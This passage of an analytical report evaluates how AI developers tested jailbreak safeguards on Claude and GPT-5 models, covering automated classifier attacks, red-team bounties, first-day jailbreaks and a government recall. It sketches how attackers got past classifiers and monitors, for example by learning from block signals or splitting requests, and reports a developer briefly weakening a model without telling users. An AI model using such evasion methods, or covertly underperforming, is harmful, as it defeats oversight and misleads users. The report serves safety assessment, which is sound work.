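The argument depends on that assumption, and Anthropic said it could not be confident of it. A novice might extract a good plan in one long session and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or who took a route to a weapon that it had not focused on. It thought it unlikely that someone would find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret, buy one on the black market, or break in through a vetted customer's less restricted account.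 In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the new measures were not intended to stop non-universal jailbreaks or misuse unrelated to these weapons.

The evidence supported the limited claim that a universal jailbreak for this kind of question now took skilled people days of work, whereas previously anyone could find one with a web search. Opus 4 was clearly safer to release with the classifiers than without them. It is much harder to say whether attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed, because that depended on monitoring and repairs that no outside test had yet measured.

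### An automated attack

The bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers continued after the launch, with rewards of up to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the maximum came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, though all such calculations assume that the attacker is a person.

On 27 November 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute used a program to attack the classifiers that then guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse after about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330. The program only had to get past the classifiers, because the testers already had a simple jailbreak for the model's own refusals. In the stronger of two set-ups, the answers that got through earned an average of 68% of the available marks on questions the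 program had not seen, compared with zero without the attack. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have qualified under its bounty and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against these classifiers. A similar run defeated the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210.

The $330 covers only the cost of running the program, which Davies and colleagues spent months developing. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing, and it withheld the code and some details. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people, so the result does not directly contradict what the company claimed in May.

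The testers also worked from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Their attack set off the classifiers a very large number of times, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned long before finding the jailbreak. Bans are a real defence, although a determined attacker might spread the queries over many accounts. Neither this test nor the public challenge measured how well bans work.

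Davies and colleagues concluded that better classifiers alone would probably not solve the problem, since a program can learn from any system that reveals whether each attempt was blocked. They recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A developer that follows this advice also needs red-teaming in which testers have to avoid detection as well as get answers.

### The next generation of classifiers

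Anthropic published the design of a replacement in January 2026. The first classifiers had judged requests and answers separately, and attackers had learned to exploit that separation. In the new system, a detector that needs very little computation monitors the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The detector passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that looks at the request and the answer together. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second classifier. Anthropic reported that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic later used classifiers of this family against hacking as well, for Claude Fable 5.

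The lower false positive rate is a substantial gain because it removes the main objection to the previous year's prototype. The evidence on robustness is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Testers had made 695,000 attempts against a version of the older design and found 13 serious flaws. Four of those were jailbreaks that got answers to every target question, and they took an average of 27 hours to find.

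The new system had thus faced less than a third as many attempts. Had it been as weak as the old one, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that testers found no universal jailbreak, and about a 12% chance that they found at most one serious flaw. The new classifiers are probably stronger, but the fact that testers found no universal jailbreak is only weak evidence of that. UK AISI's attack does not show whether they are stronger either, because the institute ran it four days before the trial on live traffic began.

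Anthropic had already seen that such a result can mislead when it tested a version between the old design and the final one in its bounty programme. Participants made 569,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as the final system faced, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools.

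## GPT-5: thousands of hours of red-teaming and jailbreaks within a day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than 400 outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking it, but at least three security companies claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. The two facts can be reconciled because the companies targeted everyday safeguards, while OpenAI had put its strongest protection around biology.

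GPT-5 is several models under one name. A fast model answers most questions, a slower "thinking" model handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Smaller "mini" versions take over when users reach their usage limits. Some of these models resist jailbreaks better than others, so test results depend on which one the tester attacked.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI had trained its earlier models to answer a request in full if it seemed harmless and to refuse if it seemed harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this goes wrong. They sent o3, the predecessor of GPT-5's thinking model, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 refused the more suspicious-sounding request and fully answered the other.

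For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

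*r = h × s*

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, so its reward, the product of the two, is 0.09. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as much as the policy allows. OpenAI also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing, which now forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but if users say they intend harm, it should refuse to give even general information.

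Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, using two models that differed only in this part of their training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe overall. This is good evidence about how the method handles ordinary users' borderline questions, but weaker evidence about how it handles attackers who keep adjusting their requests.

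### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results from StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. These are the shares of answers that stayed within OpenAI's policies:

| Type of request | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 fast | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Violence | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
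| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Sexual content | 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The thinking model did very well. The fast model failed on about one in 15 of the prompts about non-violent crime, and was no more robust overall than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The test used a fixed set of old jailbreaks, so new ones would probably succeed more often.

The system card now reports more than 5,000 hours of outside red-teaming. The launch version reported more than 9,000, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* and Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought even 22.5 hours per tester, the average based on the higher figure, was too little. The lower figure gives an average of about 12 hours.

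Most of this work concerned the thinking model. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to plan violent attacks with it and with o3, without knowing which was which. They rated the thinking model's answers as safer 65% of the time. Mowshowitz objected that such a win rate is little evidence of how dangerous the answers were. He is right, because one model's answer could be rated safer even if both models produced a usable attack plan.

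Microsoft's red team also tested the thinking model, using more than 70 in-house experts and almost a million automated conversations. It found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Multi-message attacks tailored to the model sometimes worked, but Microsoft judged that they took a lot of effort and produced only moderately harmful answers.

### The first-day jailbreaks

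SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* names three companies that claimed to have broken the model that quickly:

- NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, in three messages by SC Media's count. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, says the target was gpt-5-chat, a version built for conversation. The company tried one objective, reported one success and judged the answer by reading it.
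- Tenable also got a Molotov cocktail recipe, in four messages, and published screenshots as its evidence.
- SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the answers with its own system. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) gives the model 11 out of 100 when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), and 57 with a basic one. SPLX also published an example in which the model agreed to explain how to build a bomb.

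All three companies sell protection for AI systems and recommended it in the same posts. That may have influenced how they presented their results, though it is no reason to think they invented them. Tenable, for example, called the Molotov cocktail, a petrol bomb, an "explosive". SPLX's overall score includes "business alignment", which covers behavior such as refusing off-topic tasks or recommending a competitor. GPT-4o scored zero on that measure without a system prompt, which is unsurprising because it had no information about the business it was meant to serve. With SPLX's own hardened prompt, the product it was promoting, GPT-5's overall score was slightly lower, at 55.

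SPLX's comparison with GPT-4o is harder to dismiss. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 81 and GPT-5 scored 57, a far larger gap than any in OpenAI's benchmark results. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's findings, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the StrongREJECT results. That was a weak reply, because the benchmark contains only known jailbreaks.

Mowshowitz also quotes a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who wrote a day after the launch that jailbroken copies of GPT-5 were generating malware and running it on his own computer. Malware could be more serious than a petrol bomb recipe, but a social media post is weak evidence of how well the malware worked.

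The Molotov recipes count against safe completions. A model that checks the safety of its answers should be hard to jailbreak by hiding the purpose of a request, since step-by-step instructions for a weapon are just as usable whatever the user said beforehand. But the recipes gave little uplift, because anyone can find one online.

### The biological domain

OpenAI treated the thinking model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable and called the decision precautionary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the company could have found out more. It had trained a version of gpt-oss, the weaker open-weight model released the same week, to bring out its biological abilities, but had not done the same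 with GPT-5.

OpenAI added extra safeguards because of the rating. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a monitor, a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations to find accounts to ban. The system card says these protections cover all traffic to the thinking model and its mini version, but it does not mention the fast model.

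On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught only 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. Those figures date from July, when OpenAI tested the monitor for an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reused the monitor for GPT-5 without testing it again.

Outsiders did test the new model with biological questions:

- Nineteen people with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours on it over ten days and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI thought three of the reports contained information of practical use for a weapon, and said the monitor would have blocked all three.
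- Participants on a platform run by the testing company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, of which just under 1% produced a good jailbreak report. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI judged that the other two were grading errors.
- FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring, but it made the answers much worse.

These results are reassuring about the combined layers, but "would have blocked" is a judgement made after the fact. A tester who had seen the monitor block an answer might have changed the attack.

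None of the jailbreaks the three companies published involved biology, so they don't show whether these safeguards work. The difference in difficulty fits the UK AI Security Institute's experience that one model could take hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and minutes for other harms. Davies attributes progress against jailbreaks mainly to companies' targeted investment in safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable.

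Journalists tried more dangerous subjects that autumn. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a simple jailbreak that GPT-5 resisted in all 20 tests, a result still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The same jailbreak worked 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini, which free ChatGPT users could fall back to after ten messages in five hours. NBC does not give a separate figure for biology, so the jailbreak may not have bypassed the biological monitor. Still, testing only GPT-5 would have missed the weakness in GPT-5-mini.

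The most worrying evidence about biology came from inside OpenAI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says staff kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. Some users got step-by-step guides that, according to employees, a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts and lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. It is unclear from the summary how many of these answers came from GPT-5 or whether the users needed jailbreaks, but a count of public jailbreaks would miss failures like these.

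### What the government testers found

ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, came out three weeks before GPT-5 and was the first OpenAI product to have these biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking them in May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company helped the testers by giving them models with some safeguards removed, its internal policies, the monitor's private reasoning, and accounts that it would not ban.

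According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. Between May and August the testers' work led to more than a dozen detailed reports, some about ordinary configuration faults that let harmful text in or out unmoderated. OpenAI fixed some of these faults and improved its monitoring against the institute's universal jailbreaks. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way.

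It still found one jailbreak that got past every layer. Several others got past GPT-5's own refusals, but the monitor flagged the answers. OpenAI was still patching the successful jailbreak when it published the system card on launch day. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

That is plausible, and OpenAI had some evidence for it. In July it had sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester. But those testers were presumably not trying to hide, so the exercise does not show whether bans would stop a careful attacker in time.

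CAISI had early access to both products too, but its best-documented finding came after ChatGPT Agent's release. CAISI combined two security flaws with an attack on the AI itself, which let it take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the flaws exposed ChatGPT's users to outside attackers, fixing them has little bearing on how well GPT-5 resisted misuse by its own users, including attempts to get past its biological safeguards.

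### What the hours leave out

Experts spent 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, and outsiders then jailbroke it within a day. Many people concluded that the red-teaming had failed, but that follows only if both groups were trying to do the same thing.

The three companies needed only one forbidden answer to show a jailbreak. OpenAI's testers had already met that standard many times before the launch, and on a harder subject. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as on Gray Swan's platform, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. With so many members of the public trying, a jailbreak on the first day was close to certain. For biology, OpenAI was mainly trying to prevent a universal jailbreak that would keep giving useful answers for the weeks or months it might take to build a weapon. None of the three companies showed anything like that, though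 the UK AI Security Institute came close enough that OpenAI had to patch its system against the attack.

The total hours of testing also don't show whether the testers could have stopped the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews severe risks, concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released the model before the patch was finished. The system card does not state what result would have led the group to find the safeguards insufficient. METR, a non-profit that tested GPT-5 for dangerous autonomy, noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because such risks begin when a company uses the model internally.

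The critics have a better case on everyday harms. OpenAI's own benchmark showed that the fast model was no more robust than its predecessor, and Microsoft had warned that jailbreaks spread over several messages sometimes worked. So OpenAI probably knew such jailbreaks were possible and accepted them, much as it had with GPT-4. It may have underestimated how easy they would be, since Microsoft expected them to take a lot of effort and NeuralTrust needed three messages. However, Microsoft had tested the thinking model, while NeuralTrust attacked the chat version. A better criticism of the 5,000 hours of red-teaming is that most of them went to the thinking model, even though the fast model would answer most of the public's questions.

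## Claude Fable 5: holding back a model until its safeguards were tested

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still patching a jailbreak that government testers had found. In April 2026, Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public while it worked on safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking. Nine weeks later, it released a slightly stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. The new safeguards were much harder to beat than Anthropic's earlier ones, but the UK AI Security Institute was still attacking them on launch day and had already got partway through.

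### The restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones.

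The delay let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and it gave Anthropic time to build better safeguards. No rule forced the company to wait. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy did not determine when the restriction should end either. In the April announcement, Anthropic said it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it did not specify how much.

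Anthropic planned to try the safeguards on a weaker model first. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block high-risk hacking requests. During training, it had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking skills. Starting with a weaker model was sensible because real traffic exposes false positives and new attacks, and a safeguard failure does less damage when the model is less capable.

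When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview still needed stronger safeguards before a general release. It expected to have them ready "in the coming weeks", so it had announced a rough release date before it had the final test results. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch by moving staff from other teams.

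### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 was for the Glasswing partners and came without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic planned to open a separate programme for vetted biologists.

The difference matters a great deal in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and the model completed a simulated attack on a small company network in six of ten attempts. The network had weak security and no active defenders, and the model started with access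 to it.

Even so, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its compliance framework's two risk tiers for hacking. The upper tier is for models that can run whole cyber operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic added the new safeguards anyway, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls "mitigation by vibes". He thinks Anthropic has used its judgement well so far but that its thresholds are too high, because a threshold is meant to make a company do things it would rather not do at the time. Restricting Mythos Preview was also a good decision, but no published rule required it.

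### How the cyber safeguard works

As in the classifiers Anthropic described in January 2026, a probe, which is a detector on the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange. The response to a block is new. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their products to the model get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

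To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then added attacks that its automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses software tools on its own, because it considers such tasks the main route to widespread abuse.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 is less annoying for users than a refusal, and it gives Anthropic a clear baseline for measuring harm. A would-be attacker who triggers the classifiers gets the help that Opus 4.8 would give, which anyone could already get. Anthropic therefore needs to prevent the additional help that Fable 5 could give.

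Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in its capability tests. In one of those tests, ExploitBench, the model has to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But Anthropic says its cyber evaluations of Fable 5 did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. The conclusion therefore applies to people who ask openly, and whether it also applies to people who try to evade the safeguards depends on the red-teaming.

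A visible fallback also helps attackers, because it shows them which attempts the classifiers caught. The automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 relied on that kind of signal. For one category, requests to help develop rival frontier models, Anthropic at first tried to avoid the problem by making Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, objected that secretly weakening a model misleads its users. Anthropic apologised within two days and switched to a visible fallback, warning that a visible safeguard would have to block more harmless requests to be as robust. That was the right decision, since people cannot rely on a tool that might have been deliberately weakened.

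### The cost in harmless requests

On average, the new safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier launch. It later published the categories that the cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish, which Anthropic illustrates with examples like these:

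| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised break-in tests for a client | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Mostly allow, though the safety margin blocks a large share |
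| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with any blocks likely to be false positives |

The 5% figure includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to block, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to draft contracts may never see the fallback, while a security researcher may see it constantly. Anthropic set the model to use the fallback for most requests in biology and chemistry.

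Anthropic had a serious reason for making its biology safeguards so broad. In one exercise, teams using the model had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed its threshold for helping with new kinds of biological weapons, but it found this much less clear than with earlier models.

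The strictness also let Anthropic launch sooner, because a classifier that blocks both security tests and real attacks takes less time to build than one that can tell them apart. Anthropic openly accepted more false positives in exchange. Mowshowitz defends the choice by arguing that users who dislike falling back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases would otherwise have had Opus 4.8 in all of them. That argument is convincing for most customers. The people who lose most are defenders outside the Glasswing programme, such as the volunteer maintainers of a small software library, who cannot use Fable 5 to find the difficult flaws in their own code.

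In September Anthropic reported that the safeguards on the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

### The attacks before launch

For the red-teaming, Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks, including exploiting flaws, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect Fable 5's safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This was good test design, but it means a successful jailbreak on one of these tasks does not by itself show that Fable 5 gave an attacker a new capability.

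Gray Swan, the testing company that had also run a competition for GPT-5, hosted one public and one private bounty. Three other companies, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, attacked the safeguards, as did the UK AI Security Institute and a partner that Anthropic does not name. Most of these groups worked from Anthropic's tasks, while the institute and the unnamed partner chose their own tests.

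| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, and about five on an automated technique | Several task-specific jailbreaks |
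| 10a Labs | Similar safeguards, probably on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Some inconsistent blocking, but no tasks completed |
| Unnamed partner | Final safeguards on Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single-message requests answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Final safeguards on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single-message jailbreak, then partial success on agentic tasks |

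The automated attacker's results are the best evidence that the safeguards had improved. The attacker is an AI agent built on a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests, and it can rewind the conversation or start again when the safeguards block it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic points out that some tasks were simple and partly harmless, so the 5% may not be alarming. But the company had used attacks from its automated red-teamers to train the classifiers. If this agent was among them, the classifiers had been trained against the same attacker used to test them, and an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

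The public bounty produced two minor jailbreaks, which worked only on simpler tasks with legitimate uses and each had to be tailored to its task. Trajectory Labs got further, using one jailbreak to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks of its "production system" on more complex and realistic tasks. This is consistent with the Firefox result only because Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8, behind nearly the same safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The post does not mention that an outside team had got a working exploit past those safeguards. If the same jailbreak had worked on Fable 5, the attacker would have had the help of a model that succeeds about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's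 Firefox test.

The unnamed partner and the institute both tested the final launch version with single-message questions about hacking, but they got different results. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public and got no harmful answers. The institute's testers developed their own and had a working jailbreak within a few hours. The partner's perfect score was a good result, but it predicted very little about how well the model would resist an expert, so the fixed list clearly overstated the model's robustness.

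The institute then spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to agentic tasks. It sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The testers were working on changes that might make this possible. They warned that their results were interim, the testing window had been short, and they had adapted their methods substantially for long tasks. They therefore advised against using the time they took to compare Fable 5 with other models.

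### "No universal jailbreaks"

The launch post's main claim about robustness was that the bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card gives a less definite estimate, "on the order of 1,000 hours", which Anthropic inferred from the number of attempts. On those figures, the average attempt lasted 36 seconds, so most attempts can't have been serious efforts at a long task.

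That the bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is also only weak evidence that the Fable 5 safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. If universal jailbreaks turned up only as often as they did in that challenge, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about three times in four. The newer safeguards are probably stronger, though the tasks were different.

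The private bounty adds even less evidence. In the public bounty, one attempt in 50,000 succeeded. If a submission is comparable to an attempt, 2,000 submissions at that rate would produce no successes about 96% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its identity checks and the programme's short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. It has continued the private programme with testers paid by the hour, because participants were losing interest when they could not succeed.

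Anthropic lists three other limitations of the bounties:

- **No direct connection for programs.** Participants worked through Gray Swan's website and could not run highly automated attacks like the one that beat Anthropic's classifiers in November 2025.
- **No rewinding.** After a block, participants could not go back a step and try something else, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could.
- **A different model.** In the public bounty, the probe was trained on the same data as Fable 5's, but for Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar, though not identical.

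The first two made the bounty easier to withstand than a real attack. Trajectory Labs partly made up for this by spending about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique. The lab found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single messages and made limited progress on agentic tasks. This is mildly reassuring at best, since an outside researcher had needed weeks to reproduce the original attack.

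A footnote to the launch post, which survives in an archived copy, defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if the safeguards "were not present". The institute had not found one by that definition, but its first jailbreak apparently worked for single-message questions in several areas of hacking, including how to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic wrote that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreaks, but limited the claim to "long-form agentic tasks" and added that the institute had made progress towards one. The claim is accurate, and Anthropic deserves credit for including the institute's result, but it leaves out the safeguards on single-message questions, which the institute had already bypassed.

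A reasonable argument for concentrating on long tasks is that a criminal who gets one answer about a type of flaw still has to do most of the attack, while a criminal with a jailbroken agent can leave it to attack one target after another. If nearly all the new danger comes from long tasks, the safeguards held where it mattered most. But single answers can be valuable to people who are already skilled, and Mythos 5 is better than most human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

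### Several days of expert attack

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers were probably not perfectly robust, but that they should withstand "several days of continuous attack" from leading red-teamers. Whether they met this standard depends on what counts as withstanding an attack:

- If one harmful answer to a single message counts as a failure, the safeguards failed within hours.
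- If several steps of a malicious task count, they failed in some attempts after about two further days.
- If only reliable completion of long tasks counts, they were still holding when Anthropic released the model. But the institute had been attacking for less than three days and had not given up.

The last reading is the most favourable to Anthropic, but even on that reading the evidence was incomplete. Nobody can confirm that a system withstands several days of attack by a particular team until that team has spent several days attacking it. The other testers' results don't settle the question. 10a Labs spent 20 hours, which was too few, and Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a jailbreak, which then worked. The Trajectory Labs result fits the standard if the classifiers only had to last five days, although the team had a head start because it already had an earlier version of the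 jailbreak.

Anthropic does not seem to have made the standard a condition of release in advance. It did not mention the standard in the April announcement, or when it predicted in May that the models would be ready within weeks. It published the figure of "several days" on launch day, alongside the results. It described this as an expectation and did not say what would have happened if the safeguards had fallen short. Anthropic may have had a stricter internal rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether "several days" was a requirement or a description of how the safeguards performed.

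The tests may still have influenced the decision to launch. Anthropic called robustness testing essential to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general use, and the drop from 57% to 5% in tasks completed by the automated attacker should make a developer more willing to launch. If the attacker had still completed half the tasks, a launch in June would have been much harder to defend.

The case for releasing the model also relied on Anthropic's ability to detect attackers. The company's stated goal was to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. It began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Several days of resistance is enough only if Anthropic usually catches attackers in less time than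 that. The published red-teaming results cover how long the safeguards resisted attack, but not how soon Anthropic would have detected the testers or closed their accounts.

Mowshowitz thinks the results show that a skilled and determined attacker can get through, and concludes that in practice this is "probably fine". That seems about right for June 2026, because most attackers are less skilled than the institute's testers, and anyone the classifiers caught would get only Opus 4.8. The weakest part of the decision was its timing. Anthropic had already held back this class of model for nine weeks, and another week or two would have let the institute find out whether its partial jailbreak could become a complete one. But red-teamers can always ask for more time, and Anthropic could keep improving the classifiers after launch.

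The events after release provide little evidence either way. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported one public claim of a jailbreak within days. On 30 June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, because the company suspended access on 12 June after a US government order.

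## The recall of Claude Fable 5: how serious must a jailbreak be?

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government responded to a jailbreak of the model with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it. The jailbreak was apparently mild, since Anthropic later found that eight other models could match the worst thing Fable 5 had done. Testers can find some jailbreak for every frontier model, so recalling every model that has one would leave none on the market. A workable rule has to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and in June 2026 neither the government nor the industry had agreed on such a rule.

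### From launch to recall

The episode began with public claims that Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who had also claimed to break GPT-5, announced that he had got past the model's safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) treats his claim as unconfirmed. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. One of his readers replied that this didn't mean much, because the attack seemed to have taken all of Pliny's tricks and experience that hardly anyone else has.

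The Amazon finding took far less skill. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to get Mythos Preview. Its researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when asked, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it.

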